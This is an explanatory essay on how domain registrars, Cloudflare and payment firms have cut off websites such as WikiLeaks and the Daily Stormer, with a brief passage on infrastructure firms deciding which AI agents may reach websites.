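# How Cloudflare, domain registrars and payment firms have cut off websites, and what it suggests about control of AI agents' access

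## Which companies a website depends on and what each can cut off

Websites depend on infrastructure firms, which supply what a site needs to run or be paid but do not publish its content. They include sellers of domain names, networks that absorb attacks and payment processors. A cut-off occurs when such a firm withdraws its service from a site or an organisation. Since 2010 infrastructure firms have cut off the leak publisher WikiLeaks, the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer, the message board 8chan, the harassment forum Kiwi Farms and others, usually without a court order. The effects depended on what each firm controlled. Some sites lost their domain names, others lost their protection against attacks, and some lost only their income.

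### One page request

Suppose a small charity runs a website at a .com address, and a reader types that address into a browser. Computers on the internet find one another by numerical IP addresses, so the browser must first look up the number for that name through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The charity holds its name through a registrar, a company such as GoDaddy that registers domain names for customers. The registrar enters the name in the master database of a registry, the company that manages all domain names with a given ending. Verisign is the registry for .com. Laketić (2025), in *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows*, compares the registry to a wholesaler and the registrar to a retailer.

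Either the registrar or the registry can take the charity's name out of the domain name system (DNS). According to *EPP Status Codes* by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the DNS, a registrar does this by setting "clientHold" and a registry by setting "serverHold", and the registry's codes take precedence. Under either hold, a browser that looks up the name gets no address. The charity's pages are still on their server, but anyone who types the name or follows an old link sees an error. As Laketić notes, no content passes through the DNS. A registrar or registry that objects to one page can therefore only suspend the whole name, which also cuts off the charity's email.

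The registry's database holds only a pointer to the charity's DNS provider, whose servers give out the IP address. If that provider stops answering, the reader sees the same error. But the charity can fix this more easily because it still controls its name and can point it at another provider, usually within a day or two.

For many sites, the DNS lookup returns the address of a reverse proxy, a network such as Cloudflare's that stands between a site and its visitors, speeds up delivery and filters attacks. According to Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse*, the company's IP address appears in the DNS records of the sites behind it. The reader's browser therefore connects to Cloudflare instead of the charity's server, whose address stays hidden.

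Before loading a page, the browser checks the site's certificate, a small signed file which confirms that the site's encryption key belongs to its domain name. A certificate authority issues the certificate and can revoke it. According to a guide to the web's choke points by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group), a browser that detects the revocation will not load the page and may give the reader no way to bypass the error. Browsers check for revocation in different ways, so its effect varies. Certificates also expire, and if the authority declines to issue a new one, every browser will show a warning.

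If the proxy has a stored copy of the page, it sends that. Otherwise it fetches the page from the host, the company whose servers hold the site's files. If the host withdraws its service, the pages go offline. Prince and Starzak write in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that disabling content Cloudflare hosts takes it offline at least until someone republishes it elsewhere. Whether a host can remove a single file and leave the rest depends on the service. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing capacity, can deny service only to an entire site or account, according to Protect the Stack, a campaign by digital-rights groups. Network Solutions, which ran DNS and hosting for the site Cryptome, received a copyright complaint from Microsoft about one document there and took down the whole site because it could not remove the document alone. According to EFF, the site returned only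 after a public outcry led Microsoft to withdraw the complaint.

All this traffic crosses transit networks, which carry data between other networks. A transit network can refuse to pass on the announcement that other networks use to find a server, or accept traffic for that server and discard it (blackholing). The largest carriers, known as Tier-1 networks, can reach every other network without paying for the connection. There are only about 15 of them, according to *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), a study of the attempt to shut down Kiwi Farms. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) points out that if all of them blocked a server, most of the internet could not reach it.

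Cut-offs by transit providers are also the most likely to affect uninvolved websites. The US Chamber of Commerce once sent a copyright complaint about a parody website to Hurricane Electric, the network that connected the parody's host to the internet. When the host refused to remove the site, Hurricane Electric shut down the host's entire connection, which temporarily took hundreds of unrelated websites offline, EFF reports.

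### Why losing a reverse proxy can take a site down

When a reverse proxy drops a website, the files remain with the host and the domain name remains with the registrar. The owner can point the domain name directly at the host's server, and the site will load again, perhaps more slowly. But the server's address is then public, and no proxy protects it.

That matters because a site can be knocked offline by a DDoS attack, which floods it with traffic from many machines so that real visitors cannot get through. Such attacks are common, and anyone can hire one. Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks, which are floods of raw traffic, against its network between July and September 2026. Some 98 per cent stayed under one gigabit per second, which the company calls more than enough to overwhelm a server or website. Cloudflare has an interest in the danger because it sells protection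 against these attacks, but its judgement is plausible, since an ordinary rented server often has a connection of about that size. It also found that 96 per cent of attacks ended within ten minutes, so keeping a site down takes repeated attacks and someone willing to keep paying for them.

In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* (2017), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that content that loses the proxy does not go away but becomes slower and more vulnerable to attack. He added that attacks had grown so large that a site that upsets anyone will be knocked offline unless it has a network like Cloudflare's in front of it. Five years later, his colleague Alissa Starzak observed in *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse* that ending protection removes harmful content only if somebody then commits a DDoS attack, which is illegal in most jurisdictions.

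### One card donation

Suppose the reader then gives the charity 20 dollars by card. The donation form sends the card details to a payment processor, a company that handles payments for a merchant. The request passes through the charity's bank to a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to the donor's bank. That bank approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns along the same path in a second or two. If the payment is approved, the money follows over the next few days.

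If the processor closes the charity's account, the donation button stops working until the charity finds another processor. If the card network bars the charity, changing processor does not help, because the network's rules bind the banks and processors that handle its cards. In both cases every page still loads, and a visitor who does not try to pay may notice nothing.

The damage from a payment ban depends on how the site pays its bills. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal banned Kiwi Farms in 2016. Vu and colleagues say this and similar measures may have hurt the forum's finances, but they found no effect on its overall activity. The forum's members supplied its content, so posts could continue without card income. A charity or newsroom that pays its staff out of donations would find it much harder to keep going without those payments.

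### What decides how much a cut-off hurts

A site can survive being cut off by a company it can readily replace, but it cannot replace a registry. Only Verisign can keep a .com name working. According to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026), .com and .net together had 179.1 million of the 401.6 million registered names. A site that loses its registry has to start again under a name with a different ending, and every old link to it breaks.

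Websites have many registrars to choose from, though fewer than the official count suggests. ICANN listed 3,323 accredited registrars in September 2026, but Murphy (2026), in *DropCatch acquires 300 more registrars*, found that a single business owned almost 47 per cent of them. It holds them as numbered shell companies, which improve its chances of registering domain names when they expire. A competitor held over 500 more, which leaves about 1,300.

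Payment processors and certificate authorities are harder to replace. EFF (2022) lists both among the services with "unique chokepoint capabilities". It considers alternatives such as the cryptocurrency Monero unrealistic for anyone without significant technical skill or resources.

Cloudflare and EFF disagree about how easily a website can replace a reverse proxy. Cloudflare's *Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (2019) says that if content needs a large network to stay online, only a handful of companies can provide one. EFF concluded in 2022 that a site that loses such a service can almost always get another, though the replacement may be less polished. It also withdrew its earlier description of Cloudflare's service to Kiwi Farms as infrastructure. EFF cited the forum's quick return with the help of a free bot-detection tool, although pages loaded slightly more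 slowly and visitors occasionally had to pass a test to prove they were human.

EFF's optimism fits sites with capable owners or few enemies, but Cloudflare's older warning is closer to the truth for the rest. Cloudflare stood in front of 23.9 per cent of all websites in July 2026, and 83.9 per cent of those with a known reverse proxy, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). An earlier count by W3Techs (2025) put its nearest rival, Amazon CloudFront, at 1.6 per cent of websites. It also found that about three quarters of sites used none of the proxies it tracks, presumably because few people care to attack them. A site under constant attack has far fewer companies to choose from, and some of those will not want it as a customer. Kiwi Farms had an owner with unusual skill and persistence. Yen describes how he spent months rebuilding the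 forum on servers in several countries and writing his own filter against attacks, and doubts that most sites could do the same.

A cut-off can be almost harmless if the site gets notice. When the registrar DreamHost dropped Kiwi Farms in July 2021, it gave the forum 14 days to find a replacement, and Vu and colleagues recorded no disruption. If a registrar suspends a name without warning, the owner must negotiate a move while the site is offline. Under the ICANN policy in force in September 2026, a registrar may refuse to transfer a name during the 60 days after its registration or after a previous transfer (NiceNIC, *What Is the 60 Day Domain Transfer Lock*, 2026). A site that has just changed registrars could therefore be stuck if the new one suspends the name and refuses to release it. Files are easier to move, provided the owner has kept copies. The owner of a standalone forum controls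 its whole database and can restore it on another server, whereas a group on a social network usually loses its content when the platform removes it.

The effect of a cutoff also depends on what other providers do. Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms on 3 September 2022, and DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor that was still protecting the forum, suspended it two days later. EFF says one reason refusals spread is that people who want a site gone go to a company's supplier when the company itself resists. The supplier is further from the site and has less reason to defend it, and a proper legal review may cost more than the customer pays. Having several possible replacements helps a site little if they all respond to the same news coverage and reach the same decision.

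### The freedom to refuse a customer

An infrastructure firm can normally cut off a customer without showing that the customer has broken the law, because the firm writes the contract and its terms of service usually let it end the service at its own discretion. When Prince used this power in 2017, he wrote that Cloudflare's terms reserved the right to terminate users "at our sole discretion". For a domain name, the registration agreement between customer and registrar governs fees, transfers and renewals, according to ICANN's *Domain Name Industry*. Many firms also publish rules on acceptable use. When a customer breaks them, the provider usually removes the content, limits the site's features or suspends the account, according to *Bad Gateway*, a report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism. Few customers can bargain over these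 terms, and Prince and Starzak note that most of Cloudflare's customers pay it nothing.

A customer in the United States usually cannot rely on the constitutional right to free speech either. The Supreme Court has consistently held that the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, and Laketić concludes that private censorship of domain names does not by itself raise a constitutional problem. The position can change under a separate branch of law when officials have pressed the company to act. Europe has gone further in regulating intermediaries, but its rules for this layer are also unsettled. The preamble to the European Union's Digital Services Act mentions DNS services, registries and registrars but does not make clear which of the law's categories each belongs to.

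This history is newly relevant to people who study AI because networks and payment firms have begun to decide which AI agents they trust. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, here by visiting and using websites. A reverse proxy provider is well placed to judge these agents. According to an article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, one provider may run a site's DNS, hide its server, inspect its traffic and classify its automated users. A payment firm is in a similar position when an agent tries to buy something. An agent access switch is one company's power to decide whether an AI agent can reach many websites or services.

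## WikiLeaks loses its payment, hosting and domain services, 2010 to 2013

In December 2010 WikiLeaks lost its host, its DNS provider and most of its means of taking donations within about three weeks. No court had ordered any of the companies to act. WikiLeaks had published leaked documents from many countries since 2006, but its releases in 2010 centred on the United States. It first released a video of a US helicopter crew killing civilians in Iraq, then two large sets of military reports from Afghanistan and Iraq. On 28 November it started to publish a leaked collection of 251,287 cables between US embassies and the State Department.

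According to *A Free Irresponsible Press*, by the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler (2011), WikiLeaks gave the full collection of cables only to news organisations. In the first month it published a few hundred cables itself, almost all of which newspapers had already selected and redacted. Most of the US press reported otherwise. Of 111 newspaper stories Benkler classified, 68 wrongly stated that WikiLeaks had released thousands of cables or the whole collection. Amazon made a similar mistake when it explained why it had dropped the site.

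### The State Department's letter

On 26 November WikiLeaks wrote to the US ambassador in London to ask which people the cables might put at risk. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, replied the next day to Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, and his lawyer. He refused to negotiate and told WikiLeaks to stop publishing, return the documents and destroy its copies (U.S. State Department, 2010). Koh wrote that anyone who had supplied the material without authorisation had broken US law, and that "as long as WikiLeaks holds such material, the violation of the law is ongoing". He did not name a statute or ask any host, bank or payment firm to do anything.

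Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, praised the letter that afternoon and asked whether the State Department would release it, as emails from her account show (U.S. State Department, *Letter from Wiki*, 2015). The department released it late that night, according to Goldsmith's *Koh Letter to Wikileaks* (2010). Any company that served WikiLeaks could therefore read, before the first cable appeared, that the US government considered the law broken.

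### Amazon and the senator's staff

A few hours after the first cables came out, DDoS attacks hit the WikiLeaks site at its Swedish host, Bahnhof. WikiLeaks moved to Amazon, which had the capacity to absorb the attacks. On Tuesday 30 November, staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, who had read about the move in the press, asked Amazon for an explanation. On Wednesday morning Amazon told them it had stopped hosting the site.

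In a statement carried in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Amazon Severs Ties With WikiLeaks*, committee chairman Joe Lieberman said he wished Amazon had acted earlier, but that its decision to cut ties with WikiLeaks "should set the standard" for other companies. He called on any organisation hosting WikiLeaks to end the relationship immediately. He also said he would ask Amazon what it and other providers would do to keep stolen classified material off their services.

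Benkler describes Amazon's withdrawal as a response to this public call, but according to the committee's statement, Amazon dropped WikiLeaks after the staff's private inquiry and before Lieberman spoke. That inquiry may have been informal official pressure, an attempt by a public official to get a private firm to do something that no law or court order requires. It is unclear from the statement what the staff asked or whether they hinted at consequences.

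Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision, in a statement that Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reproduced. It said the DDoS attacks were not the reason either, because it had successfully defended against them. It cited its terms of service, saying that WikiLeaks did not own or control the rights to the cables and could not credibly have redacted 250,000 documents well enough to protect innocent people. The second argument is factually wrong, because WikiLeaks had published only a small fraction of that number. WikiLeaks did not believe the denial, according to the news report *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010). The campaign group Human Rights First (2010) asked Amazon to disclose which parts of the government had contacted it and how it had reached its decision.

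The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Senate inquiry contributed. Amazon said that it did not screen customers in advance, so its managers may have learned about WikiLeaks from the same press reports as the committee's staff. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the site was unavailable for hours that Wednesday and then returned to a Swedish provider.

### EveryDNS

The next company to withdraw was EveryDNS, which answered DNS lookups for wikileaks.org free of charge. It emailed WikiLeaks 24 hours' notice on the evening of 1 December and ended the service at 10 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 December. Amodio (2010), in *Re: wikileaks dns*, copied the company's explanation to a mailing list for network operators. EveryDNS said that the DDoS attacks on WikiLeaks threatened its service to almost 500,000 other websites, and it treated this as a breach by WikiLeaks of its rule against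 one member interfering with another's use.

EveryDNS said it took no position on the site's content, according to Datamation's *With new Swiss host WikiLeaks continues to publish*. Benkler reports no contact between the company and officials. EveryDNS blamed attacks for its decision, which is more believable than Amazon's stated reason because the attacks were real and EveryDNS earned nothing from WikiLeaks.

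Several hours later WikiLeaks reappeared at wikileaks.ch, a domain owned by the president of the Swiss Pirate Party, Deutsche Welle reported. By then its files were on servers in Sweden and France. France's industry minister called on internet companies not to host them, and two days later the French host, OVH, went offline. WikiLeaks moved the cables to a server run by Sweden's Pirate Party. Benkler found that heavy DDoS attacks on that server did little to disrupt access.

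### What PayPal said about the letter

PayPal suspended the WikiLeaks donation account on 4 December. Beckedahl's *Paypal erklärt sich irgendwie* pointed out that the account belonged to the Wau Holland Foundation, a German charity. PayPal said its acceptable use policy barred activities that "encourage, promote, facilitate or instruct others to engage in illegal activity". The Next Web's *PayPal cuts off WikiLeaks cash flow* also quoted a spokesman who said no government agency had contacted the company.

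The following Wednesday a PayPal vice-president, Osama Bedier, gave a more damaging account at a conference in Paris. He said the State Department had written in a letter that WikiLeaks' activities "were deemed illegal in the United States", and that PayPal's decision had been straightforward. Some of the audience took this to mean that PayPal had obeyed a government request.

PayPal's general counsel, John Muller, then tried to correct that impression in *Updated Statement about WikiLeaks from PayPal General Counsel*. He confirmed that PayPal had reviewed the account after the State Department publicised its letter, but repeated that no US or foreign government organisation had contacted the company. PayPal had restricted the same account in 2008 and 2009 for unrelated reasons and restored it once the holder supplied information. This time, Muller wrote, PayPal believed that WikiLeaks was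 encouraging sources to release classified material, which was probably a crime by the source. The account would stay restricted, but PayPal would release the money in it to the foundation.

Muller described Koh's letter more accurately than Bedier had. Koh wrote that sources had broken the law and that the violation continued while WikiLeaks held the documents, but he did not explicitly say that publishing them was a crime. Benkler says the letter was carefully drafted to insinuate, without asserting, that WikiLeaks had acted illegally. The last reason Muller gave, that WikiLeaks encouraged its sources, does not appear in the letter. PayPal seems to have responded to a public accusation and then supplied its own legal theory.

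### Mastercard, Visa and the banks

Mastercard announced on Monday 6 December that it was acting to stop WikiLeaks from accepting its cards. It said it would take action against organisations it believed were involved in illegal activities "until the situation is resolved", according to Silicon UK's *Visa, Mastercard Resume Wikileaks Payment Handling*. Visa followed on Tuesday. When asked why, Visa Europe said that organisations could receive money through Visa if they were legal and followed its operating rules (Satter, 2010, *WikiLeaks' payment processor to sue card companies*). Its spokesman would not say what WikiLeaks might have done wrong, because Visa investigated "on a commercially confidential basis". Mastercard declined repeated requests for comment.

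PostFinance, the Swiss postal bank, closed Assange's personal account on the same Monday, saying he had given false information about where he lived. *Banking blockade on Wikileaks broken by the Icelandic court* (2012), from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, also lists Western Union among the firms that cut off WikiLeaks from December 2010, but doesn't give the company's reason. Bank of America stopped handling payments to WikiLeaks about ten days after Visa did, citing a "reasonable belief" that WikiLeaks might be engaged in activities inconsistent with the bank's internal policies. Benkler notes that the bank may have had a private motive, because WikiLeaks was rumoured to be about to publish documents on it.

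Supporters of WikiLeaks responded with DDoS attacks on several of these companies. The Hindu reported that the attacks seriously disrupted PostFinance's service and took PayPal's blog offline for more than eight hours, but PayPal's payment service kept running. Lieberman publicly defended Mastercard when it came under attack, which shows that he approved of the decision it had already made.

Benkler found no clear evidence that any official with the power to coerce these companies had directed them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US group that later raised money for WikiLeaks, says officials had "pressured US companies". The documents support the word "pressured" for Lieberman's public call and, less certainly, for his staff's inquiry to Amazon. For the payment firms, they show only a hostile public climate and a published letter, which PayPal admits it acted on, so any claim of further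 pressure is inference.

### How two card networks closed every route

DataCell, an Icelandic hosting company, ran the card donation page for Sunshine Press, the company behind WikiLeaks. DataCell needed a payment processor licensed by the card networks. In October 2010 it signed contracts with two, Teller in Denmark and Korta in Iceland, with the stated aim of collecting donations for WikiLeaks. Both contracts ended on 7 December.

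According to DataCell's later legal complaint, quoted in emptywheel's blog post *The WikiLeaks Suit Against Visa and MasterCard* (2011), Teller investigated and found no sign that Sunshine Press had broken Visa's rules or Icelandic law. But neither Teller nor any other Visa licence holder could handle Sunshine Press's payments until Visa Europe approved. DataCell said Teller was ready to resume after its study in January 2011, but the card networks insisted that the service stay closed.

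The ban also covered DataCell's other business. Teller told the company that Visa and Mastercard would not let European processors sign it up, whether or not it worked for WikiLeaks. DataCell's chief executive, Andreas Fink, told Satter that losing card payments was "basically killing the business". According to the complaint, Visa had 68 per cent of the market and Mastercard 28 per cent, so a merchant that both refused had almost no other way to take card payments. DataCell also pointed out that the networks still served other media companies that had published the same cables.

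### A gateway opens for a day

In June 2011 DataCell threatened the card networks with a complaint under European competition law. The same month it signed an agreement with another processor, Valitor. Valitor was the Icelandic partner of Visa and Mastercard and, according to the Icelandic Competition Authority, the market leader in processing card payments for Icelandic merchants. WikiLeaks said Valitor tested and certified the payment gateway before opening it, according to Finextra's *Icelandic court orders Valitor to process WikiLeaks donations*.

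On 7 July DataCell announced that supporters could again donate by card, and said it chose to interpret this as surrender by Visa and Mastercard. *Wikileaks collectors' request denied* (Daðason, 2015) reports that Valitor closed the gateway without notice on 8 July, when donations began to arrive. According to Courthouse News, DataCell and WikiLeaks sued in the Reykjavik District Court on 14 July and sent their competition complaint to the European Commission the same day.

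In July 2012 the district court ruled that Valitor had broken its contract with DataCell and gave Valitor 14 days to reopen the gateway or pay 800,000 kronur a day. Valitor appealed, but on 24 April 2013 the Supreme Court of Iceland held that Valitor's refusal "shall be considered baseless" and that it must open the gateway as the contract required. American Banker's *Iceland's Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments* reports that the court allowed 15 days and set the same daily fine, then worth about $6,800. Computerworld's *WikiLeaks donations by Visa ruled OK in Iceland* (2013) reports that WikiLeaks asked on Twitter whether Visa would rather pay $204,000 a month in fines than lift the block.

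Valitor complied with the court order. DataCell's lawyer said on 8 May that card donations could restart that day and that Visa Europe had promised in writing not to stop them, according to American Banker's *WikiLeaks Sees Credit Card Donations Return After Court Ruling*. The order bound only Valitor, but in practice it also ended Visa Europe's resistance to the donations.

The court reportedly found that Valitor had contracted to process DataCell's payments and had no valid reason to stop. WikiLeaks called the judgment a victory for free speech, but the court did not declare that WikiLeaks had a right to card services or that its publications were lawful, and it did not find that US officials had caused the block. A processor that had refused DataCell from the start would not have breached a contract.

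The competition complaint could have led to action against the card networks themselves, because it accused them of abusing their position across Europe. In 2012 the European Commission declined to pursue the complaint, saying it had been unable to find a breach of competition law. WikiLeaks' spokesman told India TV that suits were also under way in Denmark and Belgium at the time of the district court's ruling.

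### How much money WikiLeaks lost

WikiLeaks said the block had cut off 95 per cent of its donations and cost it more than $20 million. News reports repeated both figures without an independent audit. Donations probably surged while the cables led the news, so a percentage measured from those weeks would overstate the fall from an ordinary month. The organisation was clearly short of money, however. Within a year of the block, WikiLeaks suspended publication to concentrate on fighting it, and in December 2012 the organisation said it needed nearly $1 million to continue through 2013.

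The damages case provides a partial outside check on WikiLeaks' claimed losses. In July 2013 DataCell and Sunshine Press sued for 9 billion kronur. According to *WikiLeaks and DataCell sue Visa/Valitor for 9 billion ISK* (2013), published by the pro-WikiLeaks site WL Central, about €50 million of this was for lost contributions, far more than the $20 million WikiLeaks had cited publicly. The rest covered DataCell's lost fees and revenue, and interest. By January 2015 the claim had grown to 10.3 billion kronur with interest, Vísir reported.

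The two sides then argued about the collecting company's accounts, which did not show the donations. WikiLeaks' spokesman said in Vísir's *Spokesman of Wikileaks surprised by Valitor's view* (2015) that the money had arrived later. The claimants also tried to have Valitor declared insolvent over the unpaid claim, but a court rejected the request in February 2015.

On 24 April 2019, six years after the Supreme Court's judgment, the Reykjavik District Court ordered Valitor to pay 1.2 billion kronur, about $10 million at the time. Arion Bank's *Based on the conclusion of the District Court* (2019) disclosed the ruling because the bank owned Valitor. Arion Bank's *Valitor*, part of its annual report for that year, lists the damages paid to DataCell and Sunshine Press among Valitor's large one-off costs. The award was roughly an eighth of the claim. It covered only what Valitor owed two companies,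 so it cannot establish what WikiLeaks lost worldwide, but it suggests that the €50 million estimate was much too high. It also shows that Valitor helped cause a real loss, large enough that the damages hurt the company.

### Ways round the block

WikiLeaks replaced its host and domain name within hours or days, but restoring card donations took much longer. It began to accept bitcoin in June 2011. Bitcoin payments pass directly between users, so no card company or processor can refuse them. But donors first had to obtain bitcoin, and few people then knew how.

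In December 2012 a group that included Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, launched the Freedom of the Press Foundation. It took card donations for WikiLeaks and three other organisations and passed the money on. Visa and Mastercard could close this route only by cutting off a US press-freedom group and the other organisations it funded. The journalist Glenn Greenwald, a founding board member, wrote that the main purpose was to stop the US government from ever again suffocating an independent publisher in this way.

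In December 2017, the board of the Freedom of the Press Foundation decided that the blockade by Visa, Mastercard and PayPal was over and probably had been for some time. The next month it stopped collecting donations for WikiLeaks and sent donors back to the Wau Holland Foundation, whose PayPal account had been the first payment channel to close. The Freedom of the Press Foundation credits its own efforts with ending the blockade. Those efforts kept donations reaching WikiLeaks, but the Icelandic judgment and Visa Europe's written promise better explain why direct card payments returned.

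### Benkler's argument and the companies' defence

Benkler calls the episode an "extralegal public-private partnership", though he writes that the attacks on WikiLeaks were unlikely to be a single coordinated response. He argues that the First Amendment would almost certainly have defeated US officials if they had sought a court order to remove the cables. Amazon and Visa face no such limit and have a commercial reason to avoid unpopular customers, so officials can denounce a publisher and leave the companies to act. The publisher loses its services much as it would under a court order, but no judge reviews the decision. Benkler compares this to the blacklists of the McCarthy era, when private employers punished people whom politicians had denounced.

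The cables are a good test of this argument because *The New York Times* published some of them too. It had its own presses and lawyers, and no company tried to cut it off. WikiLeaks depended on rented servers and small donations. Benkler concludes that the danger is mainly to small publishers that rely on other companies' services.

The companies said in their defence that their terms forbade customers to break the law or help others break it, and that they had applied those terms as they would to anyone. *WikiLeaks and Free Flow of Information on the Internet*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that Amazon and others are "companies, not social services", and that customers who dislike their policies can, at least in theory, go elsewhere. Muller wrote that PayPal's acceptable use policy was also part of its agreements with the companies that allowed it to process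 payments, so a breach could have endangered PayPal's own business.

A company can drop a customer it suspects of a crime without waiting for a conviction. The legal risk also turned out to be more serious than Benkler thought when he predicted that a prosecution would almost certainly fail. In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information, a charge close to PayPal's stated worry about encouraging sources. Because of the plea, no trial tested the First Amendment defence. But the companies' claim that they applied neutral rules remains weak. The card networks never identified the rule that WikiLeaks had broken, Teller found no breach, and newspapers that printed the same material kept their accounts. The advice to go elsewhere was also little use to a merchant that both Visa and Mastercard had refused.

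In 2011, Benkler expected a First Amendment suit against the US government to fail unless a direct order from the executive came to light. Courts have since said more about when official pressure on private firms violates the First Amendment. He thought a suit against an official such as Lieberman for improperly interfering with a contract was slightly more promising. WikiLeaks would have had to prove that the senator's appeals were improper and that they had caused the companies to withdraw. Even a failed suit might force the disclosure of private messages between officials and companies, which could deter officials from sending them.

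Benkler's preferred remedy was to require the companies to keep serving any customer who had not clearly broken the contract. He argued that this would also protect the companies, because a firm under pressure could reply that it was legally obliged to continue until a court ordered it to stop. In the United States, the wording of the contracts is an obstacle. Amazon's terms let it end service if it decided "in our sole discretion" that a customer might be using the service for an illegal purpose. Benkler hoped judges would read such clauses in light of the general duty to perform a contract in good faith. Iceland's Supreme Court reached a similar result for DataCell, but in that case the processor had failed to show any valid ground for ending the agreement.

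## GoDaddy, Google and Cloudflare drop the Daily Stormer, 2017

The neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer lost two registrars and its reverse proxy within three days in August 2017. As with WikiLeaks, no court had ordered the companies to act, but this time none of them cited a letter or complaint from a US official. The demands to drop the site came from the public, mainly on Twitter, after a killing that dominated the news.

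Andrew Anglin founded the Daily Stormer in 2013 and used it to promote the Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. On 12 August a man drove a car into a crowd protesting against the rally and killed Heather Heyer, who was 32. The next day Anglin published an article that mocked her body and claimed most people were glad she was dead.

### GoDaddy gives 24 hours' notice

GoDaddy was the registrar for dailystormer.com. Amy Siskind, a women's rights advocate, tweeted the article to the company and asked others to retweet her message if they wanted the site taken down. More than 6,500 people retweeted it, according to NPR's *Neo-Nazi Site Daily Stormer Is Banned By Google After Attempted Move* (2017). Late Sunday night, GoDaddy replied that the site had violated its terms of service and had 24 hours to move the domain to another provider.

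MediaPost's *GoDaddy, Google Boot Daily Stormer* reported that GoDaddy spokesman Dan Race said the article came "on the immediate heels of a violent act" and could incite more violence. If the owner did nothing within 24 hours, GoDaddy would cancel the service. Some news reports called GoDaddy the site's host, but its notice concerned only the domain name.

GoDaddy had turned down earlier requests to drop the site. According to The Week's *GoDaddy bans neo-Nazi site*, the company used to say that supporting free speech sometimes meant allowing "tasteless, ignorant content" that did not advocate violence. GoDaddy's stated rule had not changed. But the Daily Stormer had advocated the genocide of Jews long before that weekend, which is more of a call to violence than an insult to a dead woman. So the killing and the retweets explain the timing better than the wording of the site's article does.

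A post soon appeared on the site, supposedly from hackers in the activist group Anonymous, saying they had seized it and would delete it within 24 hours, the same deadline GoDaddy had set. News organisations around the world repeated the story. A Twitter account that follows Anonymous suspected a stunt, and on Monday Anglin announced that he had "retaken control", NPR reported.

### Google cancels the registration and holds the name

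Shortly before 11 a.m. US Eastern time on Monday 14 August, the site's operators moved dailystormer.com to Google's registrar through an automated sign-up. About three hours later Google said it had cancelled the registration, though this might take up to 48 hours to take effect, according to Fox Business' *Google Cancels Neo-Nazi Site Daily Stormer's Registration*. Google cited a violation of its terms of service without saying which term, and announced no grace period for the site to move elsewhere.

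GoDaddy had let the site move its domain name to another registrar, but Google did not. *Google dumps Nazi domain in hours* (Murphy, 2017) reports that the domain's public record showed the status "clientTransferProhibited", which blocks a transfer until the current registrar lifts it. The name still worked at that point, but Google then put it on clientHold, which removed it from the DNS.

EFF considered this more dangerous than GoDaddy's decision because Google "effectively took that domain name". It made a small technical mistake in blaming clientHold for the block on transfers, which came from a separate transfer lock. Transfer locks have ordinary uses, such as preventing theft, but together the two settings meant that Anglin could neither use the name nor move it to another registrar. Cancelling the registration would have been less severe, because anyone can eventually register a deleted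 name.

On 15 August the Canadian company Tucows withdrew its privacy service from dailystormer.com, which made the contact details registered for the domain public. Tucows ran the service for Google and other registrars to keep domain owners' details out of the public record. In *Clarifying the Daily Stormer issue* (2017), Tucows said that it had never been the site's host or registrar, that the site regularly incited violence, and that it would watch for attempts to transfer the domain so that its resellers could refuse them.

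Tucows normally acts on complaints about content only when it has evidence that someone has followed due legal process. It makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", such as an imminent threat of violence or crime, and said GoDaddy had responded appropriately to such circumstances. Neither company identified a particular threat, so in this case the exception covered a general fear of what readers might do after Charlottesville.

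Neylon (2017) reported in *Daily Stormer Switches to Dark Web; Tucows Pulls Whois Privacy* that the site was offline for only a few hours after Google pulled its domain name. It returned on Tor, a network that hides where its users and sites are. Tor's .onion addresses need no registrar, but readers need special software to open them, and Neylon expected the site to lose much of its public audience. The Tor Project, which develops the software, said it was disgusted by the site. It added that it could not build tools to protect journalists and activists "if we also control who uses those tools", according to Tom's Hardware's *EFF*.

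### Prince's two explanations

Cloudflare kept protecting the Daily Stormer through all of these moves. Domain Industry & Internet News noted that when the site reappeared on the ordinary web under a Russian .ru name, it still used Cloudflare for DNS and protection against attacks. On Wednesday 16 August, Cloudflare stopped both services without a notice period and barred the site's operators from signing up again. Attackers took the site down as soon as the protection ended, according to Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*.

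The decision reversed a position that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had defended for years. "A website is speech. It is not a bomb," he said in a 2013 statement quoted in Uproxx's *Cloudflare Bans White Supremacist Website The Daily Stormer, Calls Them 'A**Holes'*. Prince explained the decision twice in one day, first to his staff and then to the public.

Gizmodo's *Cloudflare CEO on Terminating Service to Neo-Nazi Site* printed the staff email in full. In it, Prince wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick the site off the internet because the people behind it were "assholes" and he had had enough. He called this "an arbitrary decision", different from what he had discussed with his senior team the day before. A source quoted in Gizmodo's *Cloudflare is No Longer Protecting Neo-Nazi Site The Daily Stormer* said employees had spent that day arguing over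 whether to keep protecting the site.

Prince's blog post a few hours later sounds more deliberate. He wrote that his team had been thorough and had discussed its policy on censorship for years. The tipping point was a claim by the people behind the Daily Stormer that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. Prince wrote that the company could not remain neutral after that. The post uses the word "arbitrary" only once, to explain that due process requires decisions to be "public and not arbitrary".

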